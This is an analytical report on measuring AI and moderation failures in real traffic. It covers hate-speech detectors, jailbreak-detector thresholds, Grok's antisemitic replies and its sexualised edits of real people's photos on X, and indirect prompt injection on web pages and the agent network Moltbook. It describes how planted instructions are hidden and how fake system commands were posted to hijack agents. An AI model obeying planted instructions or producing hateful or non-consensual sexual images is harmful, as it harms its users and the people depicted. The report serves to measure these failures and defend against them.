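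For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest. On average, 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these in English, Arabic and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples. Detectors confuse the two partly because both contain swearing, and the confusion matters more when offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones.

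Other false alarms came from tweets that reported someone else's hateful words, or that differed from hate speech by only a few letters, such as "emigration is a catastrophy". Some were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. One said of illegal migrants that "they say it themselves", and the annotators could not tell what "it" was. They labelled these replies neutral, so the detectors may have been right to flag some of them.

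In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best detector left outside the top 1% of its list. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all hate in the German sample, but academic datasets cover it much less. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in the datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while their performance was not significantly related to the amount of training data. The evidence that matching targets improves detection is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only 12 samples and they differed in several other ways.

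Whether such attacks count as hate speech depends on the definition, and the choice can change the results a great deal. On the Nigerian sample, an open-source classifier made for Nigeria scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The classifier's makers had used a definition that also partly shaped the HateDay guidelines. When the follow-up study applied Twitter's rules, Perspective scored highest in Nigeria, with just 5%. The drop in scores may partly reflect the smaller number of tweets that counted as hateful, but rarity alone would not have changed which detector scored highest.

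### Why researchers relied on keyword searches

In *Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang and Luo (2018) brought together seven public datasets of English tweets, which they believed to be the largest such collection. Researchers had built all seven by searching for keywords or hashtags. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 5.8% to 31.6% across the datasets, and Zhang and Luo thought that these proportions "reflect the real nature of data imbalance in this domain". HateDay's average share, from a random sample of tweets, is between 8 and 45 times lower.

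The main reason for using keywords was cost. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three people label each of 9,667 tweets, about 52 cents per tweet. At that price, finding 1,000 hateful tweets in a set where 31.6% are hateful would cost about $1,600. Finding them in a random sample where 0.7% are hateful would require labeling about 143,000 tweets and cost about $74,000.

Researchers used these datasets both to train and to test detectors, so a detector could score well by learning which words the original searches had used. Many papers also reported a single score for all tweets, which hid failures on hateful tweets because harmless tweets dominated the score. Zhang and Luo cite one study whose best score for recognising sexist tweets was 47 points below its overall score.

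Even very explicit keywords match many posts that aren't hateful. In the follow-up study, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call for killing members of a protected group. They found 90 matches and judged only five to be violent hate.

### GPT-5.1 on random tweets

The follow-up study also tested a much stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The study covers 540,000 tweets, 360,000 of them from random samples. The other 180,000 came from samples that were more likely to include tweets with more likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes. In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) broke Twitter's rules on hate. (The main text gives 0.42%, which doesn't match these counts.) The 0.29% rate is lower than HateDay's 0.7% largely because Twitter's rules did not list political groups as protected.

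GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision. High precision is hard to achieve because hateful tweets are so rare. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a model that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag no more than one acceptable tweet in 380 if half of its flags are to be correct. Gemini had a similar problem when Carpenter and colleagues used it to find opioid slang in a random sample of tweets.

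The instructions may have made GPT-5.1 look worse than it is. Their definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the model's false positives may have been correct under the definition it was given. A fairer test would give the model the annotators' own guidelines and ask for a score instead of a yes or no, to see whether a stricter threshold helped. OpenAI has also released stronger models since then.

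Disagreement among people limits how well any model can do. The study reports the three annotators' initial votes on 423 of the tweets that were finally labeled hateful. All three had called 103 of these tweets hateful, two had called 151 hateful, and only one had called 169 hateful. A model that disagreed with the final label on many of these tweets would be doing what trained native speakers also did at first.

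### Thresholds set on the wrong text

Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, but a platform that removes posts automatically has to choose one. A common method is to run the detector on acceptable text and pick the score that only a small share of it, such as 5%, exceeds. This works if that text resembles the text the detector will be used on.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this method on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied those thresholds to acceptable prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, checks a language model's internal activity for signs of an attack. Its false positive rate on the real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on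 which of four models it was monitoring. At the 23.6% rate measured with Llama 2, a million acceptable prompts would produce 236,000 false alarms instead of the planned 50,000.

Because only 200 prompts were used to set the threshold, chance could plausibly raise the share of acceptable prompts flagged to about 9%, but most results were higher. On a second set of real users' prompts, the share exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. In the remaining combination, the HiddenDetect detector flagged only 1.6% of acceptable prompts when it monitored Mistral, so the error can go in either direction.

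MTK's original threshold flagged too many ordinary users. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but with Llama 2, the average share of attacks MTK caught across 12 types fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one type of attack, a small change in the threshold raised the share caught from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

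These were messages to chatbots, and the monitored models are small and fairly old, so the exact figures won't carry over to social media. The lesson about method still applies, because social media posts also differ from curated text. A platform can set its threshold on a random sample of its own acceptable posts, then check it again whenever the traffic or the model changes.

### Automatic removal and human review

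Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public detectors make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically. In every language and country, even the best detector had no threshold at which both precision and sensitivity were above 50%. They acknowledge that platforms may get better results with their private models and additional information, such as a user's history and the rest of the conversation.

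Using detectors to choose posts for people to review appeared more promising. To remove more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which in English meant 5.1 million a day. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. If they read only 1% of all tweets, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most of the samples.

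The follow-up study reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it prioritizes tweets that many people are likely to see. Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all such engagement with hate. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system that ranks tweets by their hate score and early engagement. With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, the system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which figures exist, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

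Preventing 80% in all eight languages would cost 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, according to the main text. The supplement gives a range of 1.3% to 7.9%, depending on how fast moderators work and whether one or three of them read each tweet. The researchers argue that this is affordable because fines can reach 6% of revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. At the top of the range, though, the cost would exceed the EU's maximum fine. Covering just French and German would cost 0.8%.

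The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read and remove it before anyone else sees it. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes in place of views because the researchers had no view data. Real moderators would be slower and would sometimes disagree, so the benefit would probably be smaller than the simulation suggests.

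## What Grok's public replies on X show

Most conversations with chatbots are private, so only the company that runs the chatbot can take a random sample of them. Grok is an unusual exception. Since March 2025, users of X have been able to call it into any thread by tagging it, and anyone can then see the request, the reply and the number of views. Researchers can therefore count its failures in ordinary use without provoking any themselves. (Grok also has an app and a website, where conversations are private.)

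Grok's public replies cover only the requests it answered. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok answered 62% of requests. A collection that starts from its replies leaves out the other 38%, including any abusive requests that Grok ignored. Researchers can use such a collection to measure what share of Grok's replies are bad, but not how often it replies badly to a bad request.

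### Toxic replies in @GROKSET

Migliarini and colleagues collected 1,098,394 tweets in 182,707 threads, dating from March to early October 2025. They divided each day into four six-hour blocks, searched for Grok's replies in each block, and followed each reply up its thread to recover the earlier posts. They took up to 300 conversations per block in most months, but about 150 in July and the first week of August because they were testing changes to their software. About 90% of the threads are complete, and the rest lack posts that had become unavailable.

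Because the quota was the same for every block, a reply posted in a busy period was less likely to be selected than one posted in a quiet period. This makes little difference if Grok fails at a steady rate. But a spectacular failure leads many users to try to reproduce it, and the sample underrepresents replies from those hours.

Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, flagged 366 of roughly 400,000 Grok replies, or 0.09%. It labelled 150 as obscene, 117 as generally toxic, 63 as insults and 36 as sexually explicit. It labelled none as threats or identity attacks.

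The total of 366 toxic replies is the sum of the category counts, and it should count each reply only once. A reply can be both obscene and insulting, but the paper's appendix suggests that the program assigned each toxic reply to a single category. When a reply's general toxicity score exceeded 0.9, the program checked specific categories in a fixed order and kept only the first one that fitted.

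But this procedure makes the category counts hard to interpret. The program checked for identity attacks last, after obscenity, threats and insults, so it would have labelled an obscene racist reply as obscene. Some of the 366 replies may therefore have attacked someone's identity, even though the count for identity attacks is zero.

After three annotators had read all the flagged replies, the researchers concluded that Grok was usually playing a character or copying the user's tone. In one case, someone asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added curse words, and it did. In another, a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which replied with an explanation full of swear words about how heat affects muscle proteins.

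The count therefore includes both replies that swear in a style the user asked for and replies that insult somebody. Many people would call only the insults a safety failure. Even so, a stress test should include playful requests, which are far more common than hostile ones. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) classed 9.9% of a sample of 169,137 requests from March to May 2025 as humour and 0.4% as harassment.

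The true number of toxic replies is probably higher than 366. The annotators read only flagged replies, so the study doesn't show how many toxic ones Detoxify missed. Detoxify's models covered English and six other languages, but not Hindi or Arabic, which together made up 11.6% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected.

A rate of 0.09% could amount to around 16,000 toxic replies from Grok between March and September 2025. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* reports an estimate of almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, in that period. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two on X, which implies a total of about 18 million. The figure of 16,000 assumes that nearly all of those interactions were with Grok.

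### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, during the collection period, Grok posted a series of antisemitic replies, a well-documented failure that offers a check on these results. CBS News and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describe the replies. Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot as someone named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and wrote of the surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it answered Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. By that afternoon it seemed to have stopped posting text replies.

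xAI, the company that develops Grok, later apologised. Its statement, printed in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the views in existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said that the underlying language model was not the cause. NPR points to an instruction that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt (its standing instructions) that weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

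According to both accounts, the problem came from the software and instructions around the model. Testing the language model alone would probably have missed it, no matter how many hateful requests the test included. To catch it, a test would have needed the live product's instructions and the kind of threads Grok was reading on X.

Yet @GROKSET contains no reply labelled as an identity attack, possibly because X deleted the posts before the researchers could collect them. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that X deleted some of them several hours later, and NPR reports that many later disappeared. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge this kind of survivorship bias and describe their toxicity rate as a lower bound. Their dataset includes the number of tweets missing from each thread, so other researchers could check whether threads from 8 July have unusually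 large gaps.

The sample for that day was also small. At 150 conversations per six-hour block, 16 hours would yield about 400 conversations. Based on the estimate of 18 million interactions, Grok would have received about 60,000 requests in that time at its average rate. If 150 of those requests led to antisemitic replies, and each sampled conversation is treated as one request, the chance that the sample contains none of those replies is about 37%. With 450 such replies, the chance falls to 5%. The small sample could therefore explain why none were found if there were one or two hundred, but not if there were thousands.

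The third possibility is that the sample did contain antisemitic replies but Detoxify did not flag them. The remark about the surname contains no slur, and the reply about Hitler praises him without directly insulting anyone. Detectors often miss implied hate, and the program checked specific categories only if Detoxify scored a reply above 0.9 for general toxicity. The language of a reply may also have affected detection. Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reports that Grok insulted the Polish president and threatened the Turkish president in a Turkish poem. Detoxify's models covered Turkish but not Polish.

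All three explanations could be partly right. The classifier explanation is the easiest to test, because anyone can run Detoxify on the replies that news outlets quoted. If Detoxify doesn't flag them, the zero result is almost no evidence about antisemitism on any date. If it does, deletion and sparse sampling become more likely explanations.

Sixteen hours is about 0.3% of the collection period, so even a perfect classifier and a complete record would have changed the overall rate very little. If one in ten replies in those hours had been antisemitic, and traffic had been normal, the toxicity rate for the whole period would have risen from 0.09% to about 0.12%. To notice a failure like this, researchers need to calculate daily rates and collect more posts when something seems to be going wrong.

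Tests on real traffic also need to measure more than toxicity. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Those replies fall within the period @GROKSET covers, but a false claim in polite language can easily get a low toxicity score.

### Sexualised images in February and March 2026

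Grok can also edit pictures, and users have asked it to undress or sexualise people in photographs posted on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often it did so between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused their application for research access under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the 20 or so most recent conversations. They concede that this probably broke X's rules.

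They narrowed the collection down in stages:

| Stage | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Collected from the replies page | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images were still online | 50,041 |
| The model Qwen3.5 flagged the conversation | 2,643 |
| A human reviewer confirmed the abuse | 1,526 |
| The request referred to the person as someone else | 1,469 |

Using both text and images, Qwen3.5 flagged conversations in which the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The reviewer confirmed 1,526 of the 2,643 flagged conversations, a precision of about 58%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. The study gives a prevalence of 3.05% with these cases and 2.94% without them.

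The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only uncertainty about those 57 cases. Other sources of error are larger. For example, 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer online, perhaps because X or the users had removed them. The prevalence among all 51,477 image conversations would be 2.96% if none of these were abusive and 5.8% if all of them were.

Missed cases could matter just as much. Fontana and colleagues think that Qwen3.5 missed few, because its sensitivity was 98.3% on 200 conversations that three people had labelled. But half of those were conversations that the model had flagged, compared with only about one in 19 in the full collection. That sensitivity corresponds to one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. Each of those represents about 474 conversations in the full collection, so one miss suggests roughly 474 missed cases.

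That would bring the total to about 2,000, the prevalence to 4.0%, and the model's real sensitivity to about 76%. One case is very little evidence, and the 95% interval for the prevalence is about 3.1% to 8.2%. Labelling another thousand unflagged conversations would narrow the interval considerably, but the researchers had good reason to limit the work. They used a single reviewer for the 2,643 flagged conversations so that fewer people would have to see disturbing images.

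The requests were often less explicit than a test designer might expect. Most commonly, users asked for more revealing clothing (60.4% of confirmed cases), and 54.1% of cases included a request for a sexualised outfit. Some users supplied a photograph of a person and another of a costume and asked Grok to combine them. A filter that checked only the words would have little to flag in such a request. The harm comes from the combination, as with the videos whose scenes are harmless individually, and a stress test made up of blunt requests to undress someone would not cover these cases.

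### Three per cent, or less than a tenth of one per cent

The same 1,526 cases can look common or rare, depending on what one divides them by:

| Denominator | Number | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a generated image still online | 50,041 | 3.05% |
| All collected conversations with Grok | 2,039,067 | 0.075% |
| All tweets in those conversations | 5,938,326 | 0.026% |

All three percentages are correct. The first is the best guide to whether the image generator needs better safeguards, because it excludes conversations in which the generator could not have failed, such as a question about the weather. The second is better for estimating how much of Grok's public activity is abusive, and it is much lower because only 2.5% of the conversations included a generated image.

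Comparisons between studies can also mislead when their percentages have different denominators. The 3.05% for abusive images is a share of image conversations, while the 0.09% for toxic replies is a share of all replies, so comparing them directly would suggest that abusive images are more than 30 times as common as toxic text. As a share of all conversations, abusive images come to 0.075%, while toxic replies occurred in at most 0.2% of the @GROKSET threads. This comparison is still rough because the two collections differ in date and method, but it points in the opposite direction.

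None of these percentages is the failure rate on abusive requests. Calculating that rate would require counting the abusive requests that Grok refused or ignored, but Fontana and colleagues selected only conversations in which it had generated an image. If the prevalence fell next month, their method could not distinguish between Grok refusing more often and fewer people asking.

Counting cases by user shows how much suspending accounts could achieve, which the percentages per conversation do not. The confirmed cases involved 839 people, or 4.2% of those who had requested an image, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each of the 839 immediately after their first case in the sample, and none had opened a new account, the other 687 cases (45% of the total) would not have happened.

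### The weeks around New Year 2026

Sexualised images had been far more common a few weeks earlier. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to alter other people's photographs surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

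The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), an OpenAI model scored each image for sexualised content and for whether it appeared to show a child, and people checked the images flagged as showing children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

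The sample is large enough that chance error in the 65% estimate is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. A bigger uncertainty is how often the OpenAI model was wrong about images of adults, since the manual check covered only images flagged as showing children.

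The 65% also depends on CCDH's definition, which covered any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH did not examine the requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total includes an unknown number of images that people made of themselves, and the 65% is not an estimate of abuse.

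Two other analyses support CCDH's figures for women, using separate samples and slightly different dates and definitions. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) looked at 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of those people, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's own estimate for women was almost 2 million, which is a little under 43% of the total.

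CCDH classed 65% of images as abusive in early January, and Fontana and colleagues found 3% in February and March, but some of that gap comes from their different definitions. CCDH would count a bikini picture regardless of who had asked for it, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. AI Forensics is a better guide to the change because it measured minimal clothing both before and after X introduced new restrictions. The share of images showing minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January.

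Around 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. About five days later, it announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The subscription rule may have caused much of the drop to below 10%, since the drop came before or around the time of that announcement, although X could already have been tightening its filters. The rule also raised verified users' share of the images from 22% to almost all.

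Some users seem to have adapted to the second restriction. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the confirmed cases from February and March, 5.2% of the requests were for swimwear, while more than half were for other sexualised outfits or a mixture. There is no comparable breakdown for early January, so this is only weak evidence that users adapted. But a stress test that repeated the bikini requests from New Year would probably have made Grok look safer than it was.

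Evidence can also disappear quickly. By 15 January, only 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. A researcher who began collecting that day and scaled up in the same way would have estimated fewer than 7,000 such images instead of 23,000. CCDH reported the images of children to the Internet Watch Foundation, so other sexualised images may have stayed up longer.

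Regulators acted while this was going on. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom on 12 January and California's attorney general on 14 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Thirty-five American attorneys general demanded further safeguards, and the European Union opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in late January. In February, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), announced an investigation into how Grok had used personal data.

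The European Commission had also ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. If those records include the requests that Grok refused, investigators could calculate the failure rate that outside researchers cannot.

### How many people saw the replies

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 impressions (times X displayed it) and no likes, replies or reposts. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, where few people besides the participants would see the answer.

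In @GROKSET, Grok's replies received an average of 38.8 likes. The median of zero comes from a different sample, but together the two figures suggest that a small number of replies get most of the likes.

This means that counting bad replies and counting their views can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok posts 1,000 toxic replies, of which 990 would get 44 views each and ten would get 100,000 each. Those ten are 1% of the replies but would receive 96% of the views. If X deletes them before anyone sees them, the number of toxic replies falls by only 1%, while views fall by 96%. Deleting the other 990 instead would reduce the number of replies by 99% but views by only 4%.

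The antisemitic replies in July 2025 may have been a very small share of that day's output and still have reached a large audience, since users shared them and the news media quoted them. @GROKSET records each tweet's views, so researchers could calculate the 366 toxic replies' share of all views. That would be closer to Meta's measure of harmful posts, but it would still leave out replies that had spread widely before X deleted them.

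The median of 44 views comes from the spring of 2025, when most requests were for information, so it may not hold for sexualised images. Even if it does, a fake nude with 44 views can do more damage than a rude joke that a million strangers see, if the viewers include the target's classmates or colleagues. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified, although their model classified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

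## Malicious instructions in posts and pages read by AI agents

Grok undressed people in photographs because its own users asked it to. An agent that reads posts can also receive instructions from strangers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone places text where an AI agent will read it, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attacker only has to put the text on a page, in an email or in a post that the agent later opens, and doesn't need access to the agent itself.

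In laboratory tests, researchers plant malicious text and watch what the agent does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites older benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models, and tests of coding agents with success rates of 50% to 80%. These rates apply only once the text is in front of the agent. The number of agents hijacked in ordinary use depends on the product of three quantities: how much malicious text is present, how often agents read it, and how often they obey it.

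### Planted instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much indirect prompt injection is present on the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet. The searches produced 31,206 matches, and the researchers confirmed 15,387 of them, on 11,722 pages.

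Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, a part of a server's response that browsers don't display, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Two reviewers grouped the other matches by wording and context, and decided whether each was an instruction to a model or only part of a discussion of such instructions. In Common Crawl, 43% of all matches were genuine. Outside the headers, the share was about 30%, so a keyword count there would have been more than three times the true number.

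Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate prevalence, because the targeted searches were designed to find injections. It contained 9,676 pages with injections, or about one in 124,000. This is a minimum, since the phrase list covers known wording and would miss disguised instructions and most instructions in other languages.

The instructions had these apparent purposes (some had more than one):

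| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these instructions come from site owners trying to fend off programs that copy their content. Owners themselves placed 81% of the instances found in Common Crawl. They also copied each other a great deal, since 54 templates account for 95% of all instances, and the most common one just asks for random numbers. About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and many others were hidden with tiny text or text coloured to match the background.

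In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google also searched Common Crawl and again found that most simple matches were harmless discussion. It reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no figure for how common they were.

These results provide little evidence about social media. Only 220 of the instances in Common Crawl were in user comments, but the archive leaves out most social media sites, and nobody counted how many comments it contains. People who write posts usually can't set a server's headers or change a page's styling, so they mostly can't use the hiding places that are most common on the web. Google says it is preparing a separate study of social media.

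### Counting attacks on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a Reddit-like social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that can access its owner's files, passwords and online services (Fortune, 2026). An agent that obeyed a malicious post could therefore do serious damage.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days. A program that searched for fixed text patterns found 15,915 attacks and labelled 61.5% of them "API injection", 31.9% social engineering (attacks that work by persuasion), and 3.7% classic prompt injection. Classic prompt injection therefore appeared in about 590 items, or 0.12% of all posts and comments.

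The labels are doubtful, however. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post that reports a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it. The code could be misused, but publishing it isn't prompt injection. In a second scan of the same material, the researchers found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including commands to disregard earlier instructions. This is almost nine times as many as the first program labeled prompt injection, so the 3.7% depends heavily on the choice of patterns. A single agent accounted for more than 8,000 of the second scan's 25,376 matches of all kinds.

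Zhang and colleagues also conclude that social engineering was the most effective attack, because the four highest-scoring posts used it. But the top post had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and the flaw in the voting system involved sending many votes at once. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a post persuaded anyone, or even that many agents read it.

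Word lists inflate the figures further when security is a normal topic. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that security was one of six main themes on Moltbook. An agent warning others about an attack will often use the same words as the attacker. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) classes 18.4% of 39,026 posts as "action-inducing" because they contain commands or similar language, but ordinary technical advice also contains many commands.

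Two later studies took more account of meaning. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. *Form Without Function* (2026), by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and labelled a filtered set of posts and comments by comparing each one with 44,376 human-labelled posts.

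| Study | Items classified | Method | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Text patterns | 3.3% ("attacks") |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Language model, then an expert check of posts flagged as malicious | 1.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Similarity to labelled examples | 7.2% |

The two later studies define "malicious" in almost the same words, as explicit malicious intent or illegal acts such as scams and privacy leaks, yet their results differ by a factor of five. Some of the difference may be real, because the larger study includes comments and later weeks, but the method probably matters too. Zerhoudi and colleagues' program labelled 48% of all items about economics as malicious, and a warning about a cryptocurrency scam can look much like the scam itself. The 1.5% figure is more reliable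 as a minimum because an expert reviewed the flagged posts, although this review could not find malicious posts the model had missed.

The malicious category seems to leave out some prompt injections. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one person, posted 1,884 messages containing fake system commands meant to make agents upvote and follow them. These are clear examples of prompt injection, but the largest group of similar posts in the malicious category contained only about 207, so most of the 1,884 must have ended up in a milder category.

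Neither study gives a separate figure for prompt injection, so neither can be compared directly with the early 3.7%. 10a Labs sorted its malicious posts into 74 classes, including attempts to steal passwords, get agents to install untrusted software or run commands on their owners' computers, and route an agent's traffic through a stranger's server. Other classes cover scams and misinformation that could be aimed at people as easily as at agents.

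A few accounts can change all these percentages. Ten authors produced 20.5% of everything Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The two accounts behind the fake system commands also ran a second campaign, posting 4,999 messages in one minute. One week's percentages may therefore be of little use for predicting the next week's.

### How far people steered the agents

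The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). An owner can tell an agent exactly what to post. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can post at any hour.

Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals to check the site, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post regularly. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 such agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear.

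This probably overstates human influence, because an agent can check the site regularly without posting each time. Moltbook instructed agents to post when they had something to share. If an agent posts at random with probability p at each check, its score will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts after one check in ten would score about 0.95 with no human involved, and could easily score above 1 by chance if its history is short. The method can also understate human influence, since a person can schedule spam at perfectly regular intervals.

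Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Agents with irregular timing came back first. This suggests that their owners were paying closer attention, but it doesn't show that the owners chose what the agents wrote.

A malicious post poses the same danger to an agent reading it whether a person or another agent wrote it. But the counts of such posts mostly reflect a fairly small number of people experimenting with a new technology, so they are weak evidence that AI agents left to themselves would attack one another.

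### What agents read

The Moltbook counts above measure the presence of malicious instructions, not how many agents read them. Readership depends mainly on where a post appears in the feed. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how this works. By default, agents were told to check in every 30 minutes and fetch the 15 newest posts. Spam was so heavy that an ordinary post often left that list in under a minute. If agents check in at random times, a post that stays on the list for one minute will reach about one in 30 of them through the list.

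A post can appear in the feed without any agent reading it. If the feed already worked this way in January, each post in the flood of 4,999 in one minute would have been among the newest 15 for about a fifth of a second on average, and many may have had no readers. But some posts stayed on the list of popular posts for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them repeatedly. One malicious post on that list could reach more agents than thousands in the main feed, much as a few of Grok's replies got most of the attention on X.

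The presence of malicious instructions on a web page is an equally poor guide to whether agents read them, because agents don't open pages at random. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns, a payment scam and an imitation of a cryptocurrency service, in which attackers first pushed their pages up the search results, where agents were more likely to find them.

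### What agents obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would obey instructions they had found on real websites. They chose 100 different instructions and asked the models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each page in four formats. When they reduced the pages to plain text, the models obeyed in 3.9% of runs overall, and small models in 8.0%. In the other formats the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, partly because long pages overwhelmed some models. Across all formats, commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs.

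These rates are far below the 60% in the older benchmarks, but those benchmarks used attacks that researchers had designed, and the agents had tools. Many of the real instructions were crude, and the models only had to write a summary. Some models may never have received the instruction, because extracting a page's text normally discards its headers. The 3.9% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a model follows a typical planted instruction when it opens a page, and it doesn't measure how well the model would resist a skilled attacker.

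These figures suggest that an agent opening random Common Crawl pages as plain text would obey a planted instruction about once in 3 million pages. It would usually do something useless, such as printing random numbers.

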